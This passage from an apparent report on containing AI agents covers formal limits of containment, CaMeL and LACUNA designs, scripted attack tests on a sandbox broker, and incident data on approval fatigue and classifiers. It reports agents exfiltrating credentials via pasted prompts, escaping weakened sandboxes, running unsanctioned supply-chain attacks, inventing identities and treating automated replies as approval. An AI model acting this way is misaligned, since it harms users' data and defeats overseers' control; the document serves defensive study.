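The strongest-sounding argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). It builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. The argument shows that a perfect detector of harm would be able to do exactly that:

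1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm always determines correctly whether a given program, run on given data, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in a harmless simulation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T finishes on I, and causes none if T runs for ever.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes on I. Since this would work for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

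No procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. A containment procedure that stopped every harmful program and let every harmless one run would need this ability, so it cannot exist either. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) applies this argument to superintelligent AI because such a system could in principle run any program.

The result covers every possible program, including ones built to defeat the detector. It does not show that any particular program is hard to judge or that any particular sandbox leaks. A sandbox can avoid the problem by blocking some harmless actions too, or by enforcing a narrower rule that requires no prediction. For example, a kernel that blocks writes outside the project folder only has to check each request as it arrives, even if nobody could work out what the program will eventually do. Real machines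 also have finite memory and operators who set time limits, whereas Turing's proof concerns programs that may run for ever.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a mechanism that watches a program run and stops it when necessary can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at an identifiable point, such as "never write outside the folder". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule outside this class, that a centre handling security alerts must eventually resolve every incident ticket or pass it to a response team. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because blocking steps does not make the required one happen. The problem with "do no harm" is more basic, because nobody has specified which steps would break it.

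### Designs that guarantee a narrower property

Some researchers have instead built agents around a property that software can enforce. Their work is the best argument against treating all containment as probabilistic.

The most prominent example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from.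 Before it sends anything, it checks a policy, which might require that the recipient is a known contact or that the user approves.

Because the privileged model never sees the email, instructions hidden in it cannot add a step to the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. A malicious email could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's 2023 two-model design had this gap, which CaMeL's tracking and policies are meant to close.

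*LACUNA* (2026), by Zhao, Xu and colleagues from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a program, written in the language Scala, with gaps that a model fills while the program runs. The developer specifies the type of result each gap must produce. The model writes the code, and the compiler checks all of it before any of it runs. If the code uses a tool that is unavailable at that point, the compiler rejects the whole piece and returns the errors so that the model can try again. With an optional Scala feature called capture checking, the code can use a file or network connection only if the surrounding program has supplied a value that authorises it. These values are capabilities in Hardy's sense, and the limits they set apply even if an attacker fully controls the model.

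Researchers have tested both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings. The table gives the results that Zhao and colleagues report. They took CaMeL's figures from its original paper and did not rerun it.

| Model | Design | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0 of 949 | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
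| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 7 of 949 | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 1 of 949 | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 1 of 949 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% |

CaMeL's security results are very good, but estimates of how much it reduces task performance vary. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a substantial loss on a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which one agent hands parts of a job to four specialists. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Shumailov is an author of both the Peters-Gill paper and the original CaMeL paper, so the less favourable estimate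 does not come from a rival group.

LACUNA also solved fewer tasks than an ordinary tool-calling agent. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, with both using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of tasks and the ordinary agent solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which seems generous for a gap of 14 points. The gap was smaller with a weaker model, at 29.1% against 33.2%.

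### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees depend on trusted parts. CaMeL trusts the user's request and the output of some tools. LACUNA trusts the compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, and the developer's own program. LACUNA's limits on authority also need capture checking, which is still experimental, and a "safe mode" that forbids certain language features. Without that mode, its designers say, operators must treat the model's code as ordinary untrusted code. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's designers named its lack of formal treatment as a limitation. Both guarantees are sound arguments about a design, which are weaker than a proof about every line of the software that implements it.

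Neither design guarantees that an action is right. In LACUNA, code can pass every check and still do the wrong thing or call the wrong permitted tool. In CaMeL, untrusted text cannot add a step, but it can influence which of the planned steps run and distort a summary the user relies on.

Someone also has to decide what to permit. CaMeL's users must write and maintain its policies, and policies that ask the user to decide too often risk the habituation that NVIDIA warns about. LACUNA's limits are only as tight as the access the developer grants. LACUNA acknowledges that it does not block an attacker who steers the model into misusing access that the task requires, and links this to the few attacks that succeeded in its tests. The confused deputy problem therefore remains within the boundary, although the agent has less access to misuse.

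A guarantee for one agent may not extend to several working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, and 0.2% when every agent used it. In all the remaining successes, one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another, which then treated the text as coming from its user. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data will have some request for which the guarantee fails. Anthropic has also warned of the danger of one agent trusting another's output more than it should.

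The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack succeeded against it in 949 trials for each of five models, but it lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. So the security property can be restored only by redesigning the whole system, not by adding more agents that are each secure.

It would be hard to run the web-shop agent this way, because its next step depends on which tests fail and on what the new library's documentation says. A planner that cannot read untrusted text has to prepare for all the possibilities in advance. This reflects a more general trade-off between security and flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs make agents more secure because they "explicitly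 prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Companies sell coding agents largely on their ability to handle arbitrary tasks, so most operators will combine several imperfect safeguards instead.

### The arithmetic of layers

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Suppose the web-shop agent follows a malicious README 10% of the time, and the egress limit fails to stop the resulting upload 5% of the time. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing data is

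0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or one in 200. Either safeguard alone would do much worse.

Now suppose that one fault can disable both. For example, the classifier that screens README files and the egress limit might depend on the same settings file, and a bad update might replace that file. If this happens 2% of the time, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently at the original rates, the chance becomes

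0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0249,

which is about five times higher. Most of the risk now comes from the shared fault, so improving the individual safeguards achieves little. Cutting the egress limit's failure rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the total only from 2.49% to about 2.10%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce it to about 1.50%.

Operators rarely know any of these numbers, but the calculation still shows that they cannot multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards until someone has looked for common causes. Likely causes include a shared kernel, a shared settings file, and an administrator account that controls everything.

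### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Anthropic reports a single-attempt rate of about 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, so *q* = 0.001, and the formula gives 9.5% for *n* = 100. After 100 adaptive attempts, Anthropic reports a rate of only 5 to 6%, although adapting should make later attempts more effective.

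One possible explanation is rounding. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives between 4.9% and 13.9%. The single-attempt and 100-attempt figures may also come from different sets of attacks.

Alternatively, the attempts may not be independent because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 93 of every 100 test scenarios are impossible to break, and that each attempt on the other 7 succeeds one time in 70. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%. But after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 5.3% of the scenarios, because extra attempts on the 93 achieve nothing. The average does not show an operator which kind of scenario their own agent resembles.

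Repeated attempts can get past the model without getting past containment. In the layers example, a model that follows a malicious README 10% of the time will almost certainly do so at least once in 100 attempts. But if the egress limit's 5% failure rate means that one machine in twenty has the wrong settings, further attempts on a correctly configured machine will keep failing. The chance of losing data over 100 attempts is then close to 5%, up from 0.5% for a single attempt, and it rises no further however long the attacker continues. In that case, nearly all of the protection against a persistent attacker comes from the egress limit, so checking its settings is worth more than a modest improvement in the model.

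Newer models were tested differently, so their results do not show directly whether Anthropic's figures have improved. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 without CaMeL, and they found no successes in 949 trials against GPT-5.5. They caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might do better, and that large-scale tests of such attacks have broken every leading model examined. Even for non-adaptive attacks, no successes in 949 trials is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time.

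## Controlled tests of sandboxes and permission rules

Attack rates like these describe models, so to test a boundary by itself, a researcher has to assume that the model has already failed. Commey made that assumption in October 2026, running 74 scripted attacks on a coding agent in five set-ups, with the attacker in full control of the agent each time.

### Seventy-four attacks, five set-ups

Commey noticed that many published exploits against coding agents share a cause. A check approves a name, such as a file path or a command, and a later step acts on something the check did not cover. Commey's broker is designed to prevent this by checking the actual file, program or destination. Any program the broker starts runs in a sandbox under the same file rules.

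Each attack had one of five goals: to read forbidden files, change protected ones, run code outside the policy, send data to an unapproved destination, or misuse another agent's identity or a reviewer's approval. Commey checked the results independently of the broker's own report. Each secret in the test environment was a unique string, so the test software could search for it in replies and server logs after each attack. The software also checked whether protected files had changed. Eight of the attacks take effect only after the agent has finished. For three of these, the software simulated a developer returning to the project. For the other five, it checked only whether the file that a developer's tool would read contained the attacker's code.

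| Set-up | Attacks blocked | Held for a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded | Routine operations completed | Workflows completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist of commands and destinations | 8 | 0 | 66 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 18 | 0 | 56 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Broker, with no sandbox around the agent | 49 | 13 | 12 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |
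| Full system | 58 | 14 | 2 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The first row is a control. It confirms that every attack works when nothing is in the way.

Commey modelled the command sandbox on those that vendors put around the commands their agents run. Programs inside it had no network access and could write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they could read anything on the machine. Using the sandbox with the allowlist stopped ten more attacks than the allowlist alone, all aimed at the file system or at running programs. It made no difference in the other five categories, partly because the agent program ran outside the sandbox, as it does with Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

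The comparison is a little unfair to the simpler set-ups. Eleven of the attacks target signed requests and approvals, which an allowlist and a command sandbox don't offer, so these set-ups could not have blocked any of the eleven. With those attacks excluded, the command sandbox still blocks less than a third of the rest (18 of 63).

The fourth row shows why a broker also needs a sandbox. Ten attacks bypassed the broker and acted on the machine directly. All ten succeeded when nothing confined the agent. None succeeded in the full system, although one left a request waiting for a reviewer. An unconfined agent could avoid the broker's checks, which violates Anderson's first requirement that a monitor must check every access.

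### Two successes and fourteen held requests

Both successful attacks sent a secret through a permitted channel to an approved destination, in a form that the broker's scan for secrets did not recognise. Commey included them to show the limits of the guarantee, and suggests two ways to close the gap. One is to track data from the moment the agent reads it, as CaMeL does. The other is never to give one agent both the secret and a way to send it out, which would remove one of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

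The 14 held attacks are harder to score. None of them went through because the reviewer never answered during the test, but a real reviewer would have had to refuse each one. Commey also ran the system without the approval step, and 18 more attacks succeeded, a bigger difference than any other single defence made. That gives a rough idea of how the system would do with a reviewer who approves everything. Commey did not study how accurate or tired real reviewers would be. The system asked for approval 8 times in 46 routine operations, which could add up to a lot of prompts over a working day.

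The guarantee excludes kernel flaws, approved destinations and persuaded reviewers. Commey also leaves out covert channels, attacks that only stop the broker from working, and harmful files already in the project that a developer's tools would run with or without the agent. The study did not test the macOS sandbox itself for flaws.

Commey also thinks there is one kind of harm that no file rule can prevent. A coding agent edits tests and build scripts that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. If the web-shop agent put something malicious in a test, only a review of the change could catch it. The weakness is the agent's authority to edit tests, which is part of what the developer asked it to do.

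### How much weight the count can bear

Commey designed the system, wrote the attacks and built the simpler set-ups for comparison. The attacks focus on the mismatch between names and objects that the system is meant to fix, so the system should do well on them. The command sandbox would have scored much better on a suite of mostly crude attempts to overwrite files elsewhere on the machine.

Ten of the attacks are closer to an independent test because they reproduce incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist stopped none of them, the command sandbox stopped four, and the full system blocked seven and held three for review. But Commey recreated each weakness in the test environment rather than running the affected products.

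Commey's account of the prototype's flaws may be more informative than the score. While writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws that the existing attacks had missed. Seven were mismatches between a name and an object, which the design was supposed to rule out. The trusted part of the prototype has only about 3,200 lines of code, excluding libraries, and Commey was looking for exactly this problem. Commey fixed all eight flaws before the final count, but reports that extending the suite kept turning up new cases.

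The full system adds only about 4 milliseconds to a request that does no other work. The more serious problem is that three of the seven workflows failed: creating a separate Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and committing changes with a common shortcut. The web-shop agent would probably fail too, because installing a library usually requires network access and the ability to start other programs, and programs started by the broker have neither.

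### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled exercise on its own staff. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine set-up instructions, but one step was for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Across 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

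Anthropic's model-layer defences detected nothing unusual because they judge actions against the user's intent. A classifier can flag a README containing instructions to upload secrets, since the user never asked for that. Here the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. If an operator took Claude Opus 4.7's 0.1% rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as a general measure of how often Claude gives away secrets, they would be badly wrong about this case.

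Anthropic says two environmental limits would have stopped the theft. An egress limit would have blocked the upload whatever its purpose, and a file boundary would have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach. Anthropic does not describe repeating the 25 runs with these limits switched on, so this is a deduction from how the limits work. It holds as long as the outside address is not on the allowlist and the limits cover every tool the agent can use. The file boundary would also have to be configured, because Claude Code's sandbox does not restrict reads this way by default.

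Twenty-five runs are enough to show that the failure was not a fluke. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate for this prompt is probably between about 80% and 99.9%. The runs did not test other prompts or measure how many employees would have pasted this one.

After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team then added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

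### Whether models leave when they can

In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes SandboxEscapeBench, which it introduced in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of containers. Anthropic says its models have sometimes "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tests whether a model chooses to leave a sandbox when it can. The two Anthropic researchers deliberately weakened the boundary, whereas Commey assumed a hostile model and tested the boundary itself. Siren gives a model a routine task and places something useful just outside the sandbox.

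*Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes the design. The researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with a wrong setting or an easily found flaw, and put a credential, a file or a mock web service outside. Some tasks could not be finished from inside. Some instructions stressed urgency or told the model to search everywhere, but none authorised it to leave. The researchers ran six Claude models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. A second, hardened sandbox surrounded the weak one, so a model that got out could not reach any real system.

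The four most recent models looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6%, where misuse means taking an action that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The misuse rate was 12.7% for the older Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

This looks like a large improvement, but the newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested. They raised the possibility in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older models. Clubic reports that the researchers do not know whether the models' caution came from this suspicion or from training. If it came from suspicion, the same models might be less careful in real use.

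Describing the sandbox and its rules plainly had a surprisingly large effect. Models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often when their instructions included six rules, one of which was to stop and report when a task needed access the model lacked. With these rules, recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, which suggests that many of their earlier violations came from uncertainty about where the boundary was. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

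The researchers also gave models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and had a classifier check each command before it ran. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that with all these measures together, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws. The measures are all model-layer defences, and an attacker who controlled the agent would not be bound by a list of rules.

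### Attacks outside the assigned scope

AISI has tested what models do when their instructions are the only limit. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so no command reached a real computer. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

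In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack it had not been asked to carry out, planting malicious code in software other people use. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs, Astra also invented identities to deceive developers, or posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

Clearer instructions helped but did not stop the attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet after AISI had revised its prompt to restrict the exercise to a list of local systems. It often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.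 An approval step offers little protection if the agent can interpret an evasive answer as a yes. The agent cannot do this in Commey's system, because the broker decides whether an approval exists.

AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. It still considers similar behaviour possible outside a simulation, and it had already recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a July exercise on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The simulation contained no real sandbox, so the 29.2% measures how often Astra did something a boundary would have needed to stop, not how often it escaped.

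AISI suggests that sandboxing and monitoring may be needed alongside OpenAI's standard safeguards. It adds that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

### From a test to a working system

To estimate risk from these results, an operator needs to know which attacks to expect and how often. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates in Commey's categories, weighted by each category's share of real attacks. In Commey's tests of the command sandbox, 7 of 15 attacks on the file system succeeded, as did all 8 attacks that take effect after the session. Depending on the mix of attacks, the same sandbox could therefore fail against fewer than half of real attacks or against all of them. Laboratory tests cannot measure that mix, and the expected damage also depends on how many attacks arrive in a year.

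The result also applies to only one configuration. When Commey removed the file rules from the sandbox around programs and left everything else in place, seven more attacks succeeded. Tests of models are just as sensitive to their set-up. OpenAI built its own test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and ran it without production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none, the reverse of AISI's ranking. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and simulated surroundings differed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the better figure, but it acknowledges in Astra's system card that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what such tests can establish. Neither figure necessarily applies to an agent with different instructions, tools and permissions.

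Controlled tests can also miss attacks that nobody has tried. In December 2026, AISI described a test on a simulated company network that it had hardened with outside help. It had deliberately planted no way through. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was responding, and one of the standard Windows protections was off. A wrongly configured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

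GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time on the same network. An operator who tested the network with that model alone would have recorded no successful attacks.

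## What operators have learned from agents in use

Agents in daily use encounter users, files and attackers that test designers did not choose. In May 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how well containment had worked in three of its products over two years, including several failures. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, because developers got more done with it. Anthropic believes that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that greater access has increased the damage a failure could do.

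### Three products, three boundaries

The chat service claude.ai runs the code Claude writes in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. Because none of this code runs on the user's computer, the main aim is to protect Anthropic's own systems and keep customers apart. These restrictions also make the agent less useful. The web-shop upgrade, for example, would be awkward because the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot open the developer's files.

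Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs the files and tools there. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a built-in sandbox where commands run without approval. Developers still decide on exceptions, and Anthropic considers this workable because most developers can read a shell command. But a program outside the sandbox applies the limits to each command separately, so a tired user or a persuasive injected instruction can lead it to run a command without those limits.

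Claude Cowork does general office work for people who mostly can't judge shell commands, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine on the user's desktop. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside it. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component had the authority to grant an exception.

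| Product | What the agent's code can reach | What it asks of the user | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | No access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | Writes in the project folder, reads across most of the computer, approved destinations | Judging commands and exceptions | The user's attention; little delay |
| Claude Cowork | Selected folders, approved destinations, any connectors the user adds | Choosing folders and connectors | Starting a full virtual machine; less visibility for security staff |

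Anthropic later loosened Cowork's design. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent program outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the connectors that run on the user's computer, partly because they were hard to audit inside, and now treats them like any other software a user might install.

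Anthropic says that moving the agent program out of the virtual machine had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits the code. That seems right for the code, but the virtual machine no longer contains the whole agent. A company that assessed the first version would have to check its assumptions again.

### How approval prompts wear out

Claude Code's original defence depended on users reading its approval prompts. Within weeks, users showed the habituation that NVIDIA warns about, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. They approved about 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's usage data.

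Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users approved 97% of permission requests, while the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them. This difference is better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate alone, because most requests are for routine commands and an attentive developer would also approve nearly all of them. People may read more carefully when a decision is large enough to think about, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

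Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers on a real project might refuse more often. But the low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and fatigue would produce such a decline.

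Users who tire of approval prompts also change their settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned off prompts, either entirely or for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The web-shop company might believe that its agents need approval for every command, when its developers have changed the settings on their laptops to let commands run without it.

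Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve requests about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each step to watching for problems. This may be a sensible use of attention, but it only works if the user notices when the agent goes off course. That gets harder as commands grow more complex and one person supervises several agents.

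A sandbox helps by removing the need for most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure does not measure harm, and Anthropic does not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic's other response was auto mode, in which a classifier model approves or blocks each risky action. As *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, Claude Code can read files and edit the project folder without review, since the developer can inspect edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

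The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool output because it might contain injected instructions. After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

Anthropic tuned the system mainly to catch overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Agents at the company had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

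| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 agent actions from Anthropic employees' work, while the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, about nine of which were missed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

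In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to overwriting the shared history. Anthropic had not found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

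The August study suggests that few people are in the careful group. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so the two safeguards tended to miss the same commands.

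Outside tests have been less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through 81% of unauthorised actions, partly because it does not review edits inside the project folder. They caution that this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. *Shall We Approve?* describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, but the command also had effects that neither the user nor the approver expected. One overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables.

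Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt injection attempts (72 scenarios, ten times each). None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of the result. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and in its May account it calls auto mode "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

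### Data that left through an approved domain

In Anthropic's most consequential incident, data left through a channel the company had deliberately opened. Cowork has to call Anthropic's own service to work, so that address was on the allowlist. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions, and that Claude would follow them and upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's service, into an account the attacker controlled. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

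The sandbox worked as specified. The virtual machine kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, and the egress limit enforced its rule. But that rule restricted only where the data could go, and the harm depended on whose account would receive it. In Lampson's terms, this was a leak through a legitimate channel. Anthropic adds that there was nothing unusual for the model-layer defences to detect, as in the exercise in which an employee pasted a malicious prompt.

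Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as giving the agent capabilities, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Approving a domain gives the agent every function available there, and a large online service may let customers store files, publish pages or send messages at the same address. If the web-shop company approved a code-hosting site so that its agent could download a library, it might also be allowing the agent to publish the shop's code there.

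The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the credential issued for that session. Anthropic could not do this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's. It could design the fix because it knows how its own service identifies accounts. An operator whose allowlist contains dozens of other companies' domains would need similar knowledge of each one, or would have to accept that some entries permit more than intended.

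Anthropic's public claims also changed. When it introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, Anthropic wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Claude Code and Cowork are different products, but both relied on a proxy that checked destinations against a list, which is not enough to guarantee full isolation. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic wrote instead that some risk will always remain.

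### Custom components and lost visibility

Anthropic built the proxy that let the files through. The established components, including the software that runs the virtual machines, the kernel's filter on program requests, and gVisor, did not fail in any of the three products. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is usually the one an operator built itself, because the standard components have survived years of attack by capable adversaries.

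Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. Claude Code was processing a project's own settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed the vulnerabilities by delaying the processing until after the user answers.

This is one company's experience, and researchers may have looked harder at the new parts. But Commey also kept finding flaws in a small custom broker. Operators can't avoid custom code altogether, because something has to connect the agent to its sandbox. They can keep that code small and focus their reviews on it, as Anthropic says it did before launching code execution in claude.ai.

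Anthropic had not foreseen that the virtual machine used to contain Claude in Cowork would also block companies' security monitoring. Many companies install software on every work computer to detect suspicious activity, but this software could not inspect what happened inside the virtual machine. Security teams saw the agent and everything it ran as one opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

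CoSAI and the six agencies recommend both isolation and monitoring, but in Cowork, stronger isolation removed some of the monitoring that companies already had. Logs cannot fully make up for the loss, because if injected instructions lead an agent to send data through a permitted channel, the log records a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay and does not catch everything.

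### Penetration tests of two other systems

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two attacks that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 to test proprietary products. One product was an assistant that reads bug reports and proposes code changes. The other was a platform on which customers build their own chat agents. In both, the testers ran their own code on the servers that hosted the agents.

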